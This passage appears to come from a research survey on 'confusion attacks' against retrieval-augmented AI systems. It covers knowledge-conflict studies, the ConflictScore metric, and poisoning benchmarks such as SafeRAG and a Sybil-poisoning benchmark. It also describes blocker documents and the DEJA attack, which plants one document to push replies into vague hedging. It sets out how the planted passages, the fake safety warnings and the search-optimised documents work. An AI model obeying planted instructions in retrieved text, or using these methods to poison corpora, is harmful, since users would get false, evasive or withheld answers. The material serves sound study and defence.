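Assefa and Cho also looked for the choice of document inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and between layers it holds a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, called the residual stream. They took the average of these numbers over replies that used document 1 (μ₁) and over replies that used document 2 (μ₂), and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

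v = (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖

The further a new reply's numbers lie along v, the more likely the reply is to use document 2. In Qwen, this pattern was clearest at layer 13 of 24. On questions not used to calculate v, a reply from document 2 lay further along v than a reply from document 1 in 99.4% of random pairs. The result held when the documents swapped places, so it didn't depend only on their order.

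That accuracy is less surprising given that the reading was taken while the model was writing its answer. A follow-up test on 30 items suggested that a preference between the two answers appears in much earlier layers.

Steering is a stronger test, because it changes the numbers and checks whether the answer changes too. The formula is

h′ = h + δ · RMS(h) · v

where h is the residual stream at one word, RMS(h) is the typical size of its numbers, and δ sets the strength and direction of the push. The test used 100 questions in both document orders. They had selected these questions for balance, and without steering Qwen answered from document 2 in 51.5% of cases. With δ at +3 the figure was 74.7%, and with δ at −3 it was 32.2%. A random direction of the same size left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In Gemma the effect was much weaker, with 28 changed answers in 960 attempts, compared with 2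 for a random direction.

Whether Qwen reported the conflict depended on something else, and the best signal for it, which appeared at layer 17 before the reply began, was less accurate. Assefa and Cho then took 109 cases in which Qwen had ignored the instruction to report conflict and could not have answered from memory. Pushing Qwen along the layer-17 direction made it report the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second push at layer 23, away from settling on one side, raised this to 46, of which 27 left the question open. In 56 cases Qwen still picked a side without mentioning the conflict.

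Someone planting text in a corpus can't use this method, since it requires access to the model while it runs. Assefa and Cho note that an operator could reverse the direction to suppress reports of conflict. The work is relevant to confusion attacks because it found that which source a model chooses is partly separate from whether it mentions a conflict, so a change that affects one may not affect the other.

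### Larger models also leave conflicts out

Results suggest that much larger models, not just tiny ones, can fail to mention conflicts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To test context-memory conflict, they took questions that the models reliably answered correctly and added a document that argued for a wrong answer.

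In the multiple-choice version, which also drew on two older benchmarks, only about a third of the short justifications mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification, which is the part a user normally sees. Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when it mentioned the conflict, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still chose the false answer.

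When Luo and colleagues moved from multiple choice to realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An attacker who wants a model to report a dispute may therefore fail if the planted falsehood is too convincing, because the model may not flag it.

The gap between noticing and reporting also appears with other kinds of conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models incompatible instructions about which persona to adopt. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied, but in only 22% of ordinary replies. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) a stored user preference that conflicted with a written procedure. The agents described the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383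 runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Most of the silent runs consisted of a tool command with no text, so the format left little room for an explanation.

### How ConflictScore works

Assefa and Cho's judge had to compare a short reply with two documents. Longer replies contain many claims, and each may conflict with a different source. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score these longer replies. A language model first splits the reply into small factual claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.

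A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow:

- CS-C = the number of conflicted claims divided by the number of all claims.
- CS-R = the average, over all claims, of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|), where |D⁺| is the number of supporting documents and |D⁻| the number of contradicting ones.

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, four of the six claims in a reply are conflicted, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R averages 0.38. FActScore, an older method, would give the same reply a perfect score because each claim has support somewhere in the collection.

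A claim can affect the two scores differently. If every relevant document contradicts it, the claim isn't conflicted, so it adds nothing to CS-C, but it adds the maximum of 1 to the CS-R average.

### How well it detects conflict

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,293 items, each with a claim and a set of documents, and 1,280 of the items contained a conflict. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, it found 90% of the labelled conflicts, and 98% of the items it marked as conflicts had that label in the test set. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

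This is only partly a validation against human labels, because the items come from existing collections and many of their labels were produced by programs or language models. In the collection on controversial questions, for example, a web page kept its label only if two language models agreed on which side it took. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the apparent errors by hand and attributed 28 to faulty or outdated labels in the test set. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

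Many of the items without a conflict were also easy, because in most of the collections they paired one supporting document with two random documents about other questions. The controversial questions used real web pages on a single subject. On those questions, Gemini wrongly reported a conflict in 16% of the 79 items without one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29%. A system that warns users about conflict would raise some false alarms on such topics even when no attacker has planted text.

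The test also covers only the detection of conflicts between documents. It doesn't compare the final scores with people's judgements of whether a whole reply was open about the disagreement.

### Asking for balance barely changed the scores

Liu and colleagues next gave three models conflicting web pages and asked for three-paragraph reports on 100 topics. One prompt made no mention of conflict. A second asked the model to be cautious and acknowledge other views, and a third gave detailed rules, such as to attribute information and avoid firm claims unless the sources agreed. The average CS-C values were:

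| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt. The largest improvement was about two points, and Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring may partly explain why the models seemed to ignore the instructions. A report that follows the instructions might attribute one claim to one source and the opposite claim to another. If the scorer splits these into separate claims, each has documents for and against it, so both count as conflicted. Liu and colleagues also treat all sources as equal, so a planted page counts as much as an encyclopedia article.

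The other test used the detected conflicts to correct answers. Four models used ten search results to answer two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model then received a list of the conflicts ConflictScore had found in its reply and answered again.

Accuracy rose in all four, by between 1.0 and 4.1 points. The gain over a control prompt that only told the model to weigh the evidence was 0.8 to 2.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite benefited most. Among its answers with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right ones to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 and changed 8 of 207 to wrong ones, a net gain of eight answers.

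One case shows how an attacker might exploit this kind of feedback. A model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned. It switched to the wrong answer after receiving feedback about several authoritative-looking pages with incorrect information. Because the test offered only two options, it can't show whether conflict feedback also makes free-text replies vaguer.

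### An accurate report and an empty hedge

The lighthouse at Tarnholt, the invented example from the first section, shows what a score based on conflicted claims can miss. Of the five passages, two date its entry into service to 1887, one to 1894 and one to 1879, and the fifth gives no date. Suppose the model replies:

"Accounts of the lighthouse's early years vary, and the exact date remains a matter of debate."

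This is an empty hedge. It names no rival date and no source, so a reader has nothing to check. It would also fit almost any other five passages about an old building. An accurate report of the same disagreement would be:

"The lighthouse probably entered service in 1887, the year given in the harbour history and a travel guide, although a local-history page lists 1894 and a heritage listing gives 1879."

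A reader can check the heritage listing for that date. If the model had received different passages, this sentence would probably be false. The report also still answers the question, although a reply could accurately list all three dates without choosing one.

Applying the ConflictScore formulas by hand gives an awkward result:

| Reply | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "1887", with no mention of conflict | 1 | 0.50 |
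| Accurate report, split into one claim per date | 1 | 0.67 |
| Accurate report, kept as one claim | 0 | 0 |
| Empty hedge | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that each dated passage counts as partial support for the combined claim. The last row assumes that the scorer finds passages that support the statement that accounts vary and none that contradict it. Under these assumptions, the hedge ties for the best score, while the accurate report can get either the best or the worst, depending on how the scorer splits it. ConflictScore detects overconfidence, which an empty hedge doesn't show. Detecting evasion requires a measure of usefulness, such as the Answer Utility Score, discussed later with the DEJA attack.

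Asking for the rival answer also helps when the attacker has planted a single passage that only claims that sources disagree, because then no passage gives a second year.

An answer that accurately reports a disagreement between sources may still give a falsehood more credibility than it deserves. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) matches the right response to the cause of the conflict. A model should present opposing opinions neutrally, prefer recent information when the facts have changed, and disregard a source that is wrong. The best system tested identified the cause correctly in 70% of cases. All the systems were worst at recognizing misinformation, but this result is weak because the test included only four cases of it. A model that mistakes a planted date for a genuine dispute would write a balanced reply, as a confusion attacker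 hopes.

### What this means for an attacker

A model that silently picks a side is a poor target for an attack meant to produce vague answers. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen left the question open in only 8 of 1,443 replies. It is a good target, though, for an attack that pushes a single answer. From the 1,500 questions, Assefa and Cho drew 675 replies that followed the misleading document and 675 that resisted it, so the model apparently followed the misleading document at least 45% of the time. An attacker can try to raise that rate by changing the order or wording of the text, and the user will see a firm answer whichever document the model follows.

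The instruction to report conflict makes a planted document more visible, which helps users who would otherwise have received a false answer. But it also means that an attacker can succeed without getting the model to accept a false claim. The claim only has to be believable enough for the model to report it as a second side, and the model may then withhold an answer it would have given from a clean corpus. The rise in open replies from 0.6% to 22.4% gives some idea of the size of this effect, although it comes from one very small model with evenly matched documents.

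A model would be hardest to attack if it reported that the sources disagree and still chose the better-supported answer. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can sometimes do this, since replies that flagged the false document usually kept the correct answer. However, those models could already answer correctly without the documents. On an obscure question, such as when a small lighthouse was built, they would have to choose an answer based on the merits of the passages.

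### How readers take ambiguous replies

The harm from a vague reply depends on what readers conclude from it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a study of 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. The study tested replies to a user's false statement and didn't involve conflicting documents. But its "indirect pushback" category includes replies that call the statement controversial or contested, and a model might hedge about a planted dispute in the same way.

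Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. Depending on the group, the replies refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or only affirmed it. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made ratings more accurate. Participants marked the false statement as inaccurate in 47% of English ratings and 44% of German ones after explicit refutation, compared with 29% in both languages after indirect pushback.

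The results differed for Chinese speakers, among whom only affirmation followed by indirect pushback produced a significant correction. They had more formal education on average and saw a different set of statements, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

The setting probably made the pushback easy to miss. The researchers had told participants to pick out good search terms, and replies of this kind averaged about 47 lines, with only two or three lines of pushback. Someone who asks a direct question and gets a two-sentence hedge would be more likely to notice it. Still, the results suggest that many readers don't treat "this is contested" as a warning that a statement is false. If a user already believes the planted date, a vague reply may leave that belief in place.

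In a separate user experiment, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed replies in a moderately confident tone did the most to move people towards the AI's position. A reply that favours the attacker's date but admits a little doubt might therefore convince more readers than a flat assertion, although the experiment did not test replies to conflicting sources.

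## Benchmarks that plant conflicting passages

The conflicts in the last two sections arose without an attacker. Security researchers have also built benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that plant false passages to test how RAG systems respond. Most of these benchmarks count how often the planted claim appears in the answer. This is a poor measure of confusion because vague answers and refusals are counted as failed attacks.

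### Turning a true passage into a rival

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) plants contradictions among passages from Chinese news reports. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote a broad question about each report and picked out eight sentences that help to answer it. After manual checks, 100 questions remained. These are what, why or how questions, so a full answer draws on several of the sentences.

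For the conflict task, annotators with a background in journalism chose the sentence that would be easiest to turn into a convincing contradiction. They changed as little as possible, reworded the sentence where that made it more believable, and kept the facts that tied it to the question. In one true sentence, they changed the market-implied chance of a quarter-point cut in US interest rates at the Federal Reserve's September meeting from 61% to 69%, and the chance of a half-point cut from 39% to 31%.

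The altered sentence must keep the key facts because if it described a different meeting, both sentences could be true and the conflict would disappear. The example in the appendix breaks this rule by naming the December meeting, probably by mistake. Liang and colleagues had people write the conflicts because they considered the work too delicate to automate fully.

The corpus for each question held three passages: the altered one, its original and an unrelated true passage. The system gave the model only two of them, so a prompt could contain the altered passage and the unrelated one, with nothing to contradict the false statement. Some of the recorded failures may come from such prompts.

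The benchmark has three other attack types. "Silver noise" fills the prompt with passages that repeat one part of the answer and crowd out the rest, and a "soft ad" inserts an advertisement into a true passage. "White denial of service" plants a fake safety warning that the retrieved evidence is badly distorted and that the model should refuse to answer.

The fake warning comes closest to a confusion attack because it aims to make the model abstain. Like the single-passage method in the first section, it casts doubt on the evidence without offering a rival answer. However, it also gives the model a direct instruction, so its success doesn't show that doubt alone would make the model abstain.

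### Conflict and refusal in the same benchmark

Liang and colleagues tested four retrievers, two filters and eight language models. They scored replies to the conflict task in two ways. The first, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of altered facts that appear in the replies. For the second, a language model reads each reply and marks a list of true and altered statements as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the reply. The resulting F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model identifies most of the true and altered statements and mislabels few.

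They report the share of attacks that failed, which converts to these success rates:

| Model | Conflict: ASR | Conflict: F1 | Fake warning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 0.40 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 0.36 | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 0.36 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0.36 | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 0.49 | 43% |
| Qwen 14B | 35% | 0.50 | 71% |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 0.48 | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 0.60 | 0% |

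The fake warning worked far better than the altered fact against most of the models, including all the GPT models. It had no effect on two of the smaller models. Liang and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more sensitive to such text. All eight models are now old, and developers have had time to train newer ones against planted instructions.

On the conflict task, ChatGLM has the best F1 score but the worst ASR. A reply can repeat an altered fact and still convey most of the true ones, so neither score fully measures the damage.

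Liang and colleagues note that conflicting text can produce vague answers, but they don't measure vagueness. If a model answers the interest-rate question with a paragraph on market uncertainty and no percentages, the attack counts as failed under ASR because the reply contains no altered figure. F1 falls because the evaluator can't judge either statement, but it would also fall if the model had left out a detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low F1 and low ASR could therefore reflect evasive replies, incomplete replies or a mixture.

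One of the two filters compresses the passages into a summary before the model reads them. This helped against the fake warning and the advertisements, but it made the conflict task harder because the summary lost details of the disagreement the model was supposed to report.

All the attacks did more damage when the researchers inserted the text after filtering than when they put it in the corpus. An outsider can usually add text only to the corpus, so the results for later stages overstate what most attackers could do.

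### A contradiction inside one document

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested newer models on documents that contradict themselves. They meant the documents to imitate a neglected knowledge base, but an attacker's edit to an accurate page could have the same form. They turned four-option exam questions into short reference articles that state the right answer. For the contradiction condition, a language model added a statement that another option is correct. For comparison, they made documents in which a wrong answer replaced the right one.

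The accuracy on 700 questions, averaged over three degrees of severity for the altered documents, was:

| Model | No document | Correct document | Self-contradicting document | False document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 29.9% |
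| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

Four of the five models did worse with a self-contradicting document than with no document, even though the document contained the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from having the right answer there. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the contradictions much better, although it had known fewer of the answers without documents than Sonnet 4 or Qwen3-32B. Knowing a subject well apparently does not guarantee that a model will resist contradictions about it.

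Contradictions of moderate severity lowered scores the most for four of the models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% on these, compared with about 56% on both the hedged and the boldly worded ones. The model that wrote the contradictions also set their severity, and nobody checked whether people would agree with its ratings, so the pattern may reflect how that one model writes.

These results are weak evidence of indecision. The scoring counts the first A, B, C or D in a reply as the answer, so it can't distinguish a refusal from a wrong choice. A model that chose at random between the two stated answers would score about 50%. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B scored lower, which suggests they usually chose the answer in the added statement.

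### Sorting replies into four groups

A better test would record what a model does when it gives neither the true answer nor the planted one. Park and Lee (2024) made an early attempt in *Toward Robust RALMs*. They inserted one conflicting passage among five retrieved ones and looked only at questions the model had answered correctly before the insertion. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini kept the correct answer in 75% of cases, switched to the planted one in 16%, and gave neither in 9%. Across the eight models, the share of cases with neither answer ranged from 5% to 11%, but this combines refusals with unrelated wrong answers.

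*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests an attack that plants six passages supporting the same false answer. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single party poses as many. Here, the passages are worded differently so that they look like independent sources and get past filters for near-duplicates. Because the attack promotes a single answer, any indecision it causes is a by-product, and the results are indirect evidence about confusion attacks.

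A program sorts each reply into one of four groups:

- **Correct:** the reply matches the true answer.
- **Hijacked:** it matches the attacker's answer.
- **Abstaining:** it matches a stock phrase for not knowing.
- **Drifting:** it matches none of these.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of replies that were hijacked. Drifting replies are mostly ordinary wrong answers. One of the researchers checked 250 of them from runs without planted text and judged 84% to be real errors. Another 15% contained the right answer in a form the program did not recognize.

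The prompt included example answers of one to three words and an example of replying "unknown". This format encouraged models to abstain and left them almost no room to answer vaguely. If a model had still written an evasive sentence, the program would normally have put it in the drifting group.

### Abstention fell under the ordinary attack

Lee and Kim ran five models on 2,982 questions under three conditions. In the clean condition, the models read ten passages from Wikipedia. In the attack condition, the six planted passages could also be retrieved, and on average about four of them were among the ten. In the forced-exposure condition, the models always read six planted passages, two that supported the true answer and two fillers. This removed the variation in retrieval, so that the results would show how each model handles a known conflict.

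With one of the two retrieval systems they tested, the shares of abstaining and drifting replies were:

| Model | Abstaining: clean | Attack | Forced | Drifting: clean | Attack | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 14.2% | 36.0% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.5% | 23.5% | 48.7% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0% | 19.3% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 32.9% | 41.0% |
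| GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 21.5% | 42.8% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 25.7% | 27.4% | 23.3% |

Across both retrieval systems, abstention and drift together made up 47% to 66% of outputs under attack. Lee and Kim emphasize that ASR and accuracy alone don't show how many of these outputs are refusals and how many are wrong answers.

Abstention and drift together made up 52% to 71% of outputs in the clean runs, and their combined share fell in every model under attack, so the figure doesn't mean that the attack made the models indecisive. Abstention fell by 2 to 12 points, while the share of hijacked replies rose by 14 to 21 points. The planted passages probably supplied an answer where a model would otherwise have found none.

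Under forced exposure, by contrast, abstention rose in four of the five models and nearly doubled in Llama-3.1-70B. The cause isn't certain, because this condition has more planted passages and fewer genuine ones than the ordinary attack, and their positions are fixed. But the result suggests that the same planted text can reduce abstention in one mixture of passages and increase it in another.

Lee and Kim fixed the six-to-two ratio in advance and didn't test others. They also warn that forced exposure doesn't estimate how an attack would perform on a working system, where the attacker can't guarantee which passages the model reads.

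### Equal success rates, different damage

Under forced exposure, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same ASR (21.2% and 21.0%) and accuracy (18.9% and 18.4%). But Qwen abstained on 36.0% of the questions and GPT-OSS on 19.5%. GPT-OSS drifted more often, by 17.2 points.

Part of that contrast is an artefact. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Lee and Kim capped the length of its output. Between 14% and 23% of its outputs on these questions hit the limit and were counted as drift, which is enough to explain most or all of the difference in drift. Some of those replies might have ended in abstention, so the true difference in abstention may be smaller too.

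The general problem with ASR doesn't depend on these two models. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions, first from a clean corpus and then from a poisoned one:

| Outcome | Model A, clean | Model A, poisoned | Model B, clean | Model B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Attacker's answer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Abstains | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Some other answer | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

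Both models have an ASR of 20% and lose 40 correct answers. The poisoning mainly makes Model A refuse, which users and operators can see. It makes Model B give false answers that look like any others, and only a third of these are answers the attacker chose. A defence that made Model A less likely to abstain could make it behave like Model B without changing its ASR. A confusion attacker who wanted refusals would have done well against Model A, but the ASR would be the same for both attacks.

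### Following each question through both runs

Even the four totals can miss damage. Model B abstains ten times before the poisoning and ten times after it, but possibly on different questions. The poisoning might have turned ten correct answers into abstentions and the original ten abstentions into false answers.

Lee and Kim avoid this problem by pairing the runs. They take the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean run and work out what share of them ended up in each group under forced exposure:

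| Model | Still correct | Hijacked | Abstaining | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

This is the benchmark's best evidence on confusion attacks, since it counts only questions that the system answered correctly before the poisoning. In four of the five models, abstention was the most common outcome. Llama-3.1-70B answered 46.4% of all questions correctly in the clean run. Under forced exposure, it abstained on 46.4% of the questions it had answered correctly. The planted text therefore replaced a correct answer with a refusal on about 22% of all questions, and with the attacker's answer on about 10%.

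GPT-OSS shows why the pairing is useful. Its total abstention fell from 27.0% to 19.5% with the conflict, but it also abstained on 17.3% of the questions it had answered correctly before. The total alone doesn't show these new refusals, which make up about two fifths of its abstentions under forced exposure.

A paired table still can't prove that the model noticed a conflict. When six of the ten passages are planted, a model that abstains by replying only "unknown" may have weighed the two sides and been unable to choose, or it may have failed to find the two true passages among the others.

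### A failed attack that did more damage

Lee and Kim also compared the six varied passages with six near-identical copies of one passage. They used 500 questions, forced exposure and Qwen2.5-72B:

| Planted passages | Correct | Hijacked | Abstaining | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The copies failed as measured by attack success rate (ASR), hijacking only 4.0% of replies. But the model gave fewer correct answers and abstained more often with the copies than with the varied passages, so an attacker who wanted to make the system useless would have preferred the copies. The copies would be easier to stop, though, because a simple check for shared words caught every set of copies and none of the varied sets.

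The quality of the planted text also affected the outcome. Lee and Kim checked 100 of the sets by hand and found that all six passages properly supported the false answer in only 76. On those 76, the ASR was 3.6 points higher on average than on the full set of questions, and the stronger models drifted less. Some of the drift probably came from planted passages that were muddled or contradicted each other. Such passages are a flaw in an attack that aims for one chosen answer, but a confusion attacker might plant them on purpose.

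### Doubt that helps one false answer win

*Divide and Doubt*, the single-answer attack from the first section, creates the conflict deliberately. One passage questions the evidence for the true answer without naming that answer or calling it false. It then reports that a later or independent check supports the attacker's answer. If the model detects the disagreement, this passage gives it a reason to choose the attacker's answer.

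The researchers measured the value of the doubting passage by replacing it with another passage of direct support. These are the average success rates over two question sets, three small models and nine system designs, eight of which included a defence:

| Planted passages | All direct support | One doubting passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% |
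| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

Including a doubting passage added between 6.4 and 7.3 points. Three planted passages that included a doubting one did slightly better than five that didn't. The researchers wrote each set from scratch, so some of the difference may come from the other passages, but the gain was consistent across all four sizes.

The result suggests that doubt can make a model more willing to accept a false answer if the text also offers a way to resolve the doubt. A confusion attacker would plant the doubt without a resolution, which the study didn't test. The study also didn't report how often the models abstained.

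The failures could therefore include many confused answers. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded in 29% of cases against TrustRAG, a defence that filters out clusters of similar passages, when the attacker had no access to the retriever. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded in 2% under the same conditions. In the 71% of cases where the first attack failed, the model might have given the true answer, refused, or reported both answers without choosing.

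The scoring rule makes the last possibility easy to miss. An attack succeeds only if the reply gives the false answer and omits the true one, so a reply that gives both counts as a failure. *PoisonedRAG* would count the same reply as a success, as would the attack success rate that Liang and colleagues used. Lee and Kim score it by whichever answer comes first. An attack that made every model answer "1887 or 1894" could therefore score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the benchmark.

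## DEJA: one document that makes answers vague

Most of the attacks in the last section promote a falsehood, and any indecision is a side effect. Other attacks are designed to prevent a system from giving any useful answer. One from 2024 made systems openly refuse questions, while DEJA, published in April 2026, makes them write fluent but noncommittal replies.

### Blocker documents

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one planted document, which they called a blocker document, could make a RAG system refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. A business owner might plant one to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A refusal contains no claims to fact-check, and people are used to seeing language models refuse.

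A blocker starts with the question itself, which put the document among the retrieved passages more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document causes the refusal. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of producing that text: a direct order to ignore the other passages, a short passage written by GPT-4 Turbo, and an automated search. The search starts from a meaningless string and changes one word fragment at a time, keeping whichever version brings the system's reply closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever or model the system uses, but does need roughly 5,000 replies from it for each question, based on 32 candidates per round and about 160 rounds on average.

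The tests used six open models and 100 questions from each of two question sets, and counted only questions that the clean system had answered. Blockers from the search prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of these questions, depending on the model, the retriever, the question set and the type of refusal. The passages by GPT-4 Turbo prevented between 1% and 53%. Direct orders prevented as many as 90% in some settings, but they work only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

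The search produces gibberish, which is easy to detect. A common check is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of word fragments and p is the probability the model assigns to each fragment based on those before it. The blockers had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary passages. Blockers made on the six open models also transferred badly to larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preventing answers to at most 13% of questions.

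An attacker therefore had to choose between readable text that usually failed and gibberish that worked more often but was easy to filter. DEJA searches over readable text.

### How DEJA builds its document

DEJA stands for Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack. Zhang and colleagues designed it to produce soft failures, or vague answers. Each document has three parts:

- **The question**, which helps the retriever to find the document.
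- **A bridge**, which uses many words related to the topic and introduces the idea that the records are complicated. It helps the document to rank highly and leads smoothly into what follows.
- **A final passage**, which presents the answer as disputed or otherwise out of reach.

The final passage follows one of six themes, and a language model picks the one that best suits the question. Only one theme claims that authoritative sources conflict, so DEJA is only partly a confusion attack in the strict sense. The other five present the question as a matter of opinion, restricted by some procedure, too complex, lacking complete information, or dependent on the user's circumstances. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each theme was chosen or which worked best.

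A language model drafts several versions of the final passage. The attacker puts each version into the document and collects the system's reply, and a judge model scores how useful the reply is. The search keeps the versions with the best results, and a language model revises them, combines them or tries a new approach. The search takes three to five rounds on average. With five to ten candidates per round, the attacker needs about 15 to 50 replies for each question, a tiny fraction of what the blocker search needs.

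### The Answer Utility Score

The judge gives each reply an Answer Utility Score from 1 to 5, based on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information instead of padding.

| Score | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Answers concisely, with specific facts and a definite conclusion |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers well but is slightly wordy |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks precision or important details |
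| 2.0–3.5 | Is fluent and on topic but avoids committing to the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Refuses, or reports that there isn't enough information |

A reply between 2.0 and 3.5 counts as vague, and one below 2.0 counts as a refusal. DEJA aims for a score u of 3.0. Its search ranks each candidate by

fitness = 1 / (D + 0.01)

where D is the distance |u − 3|, multiplied by 1.5 if u is above 3.5. A candidate that produces a reply scoring 3.1 has a fitness of about 9. One that produces a 2.0 has a fitness of about 1, and one that produces a 4.0 about 0.7. The search thus avoids both refusals and useful answers, but it penalizes useful answers more.

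Unlike semantic entropy and ConflictScore, this score should detect a model that gives the same empty hedge every time.

However, the score depends only on the question and the reply, not on the passages, so the judge can't tell a justified hedge from an unjustified one. It may also give full marks to a specific falsehood. In the paper's example, the clean system was asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. It answered Bass Lake, California, and the judge gave this 5.0. The film was shot there, but the story is set in Wisconsin.

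After the poisoning, the system replied that some references give Bass Lake while others give Huntington Lake or Lake Arrowhead, and it advised the user to consult several sources. That reply scored 2.8, although it still contained the original answer.

### Results on older models

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and FiQA, which covers financial advice. They kept only questions on which the clean system scored at least 4.0, which left 67 to 95 per set in the main test, depending on the model. The system normally gave the model five passages, but during attacks it gave six so that the planted document couldn't cause a vague answer by pushing out a genuine passage.

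For comparison, they adapted the blocker attack and two others to aim for vague answers instead of their usual goals. These are the main results for DEJA and the adapted blocker attack:

| Question set and model | DEJA: vague | DEJA: refused | Blocker: vague | Blocker: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 92.3% | 1.0% | 39.0% | 33.3% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-13B | 88.2% | 1.9% | 38.7% | 12.7% |
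| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 81.8% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B | 79.9% | 13.7% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | 82.1% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 4.5% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| FiQA, Llama-2-7B | 98.5% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 14.0% |
| FiQA, Llama-2-13B | 97.8% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 9.0% |
| FiQA, Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 5.0% |

DEJA produced far more vague answers than the adapted blocker attack on the two factual sets. The gap was smaller on FiQA, probably because hedging is already common in replies about financial decisions.

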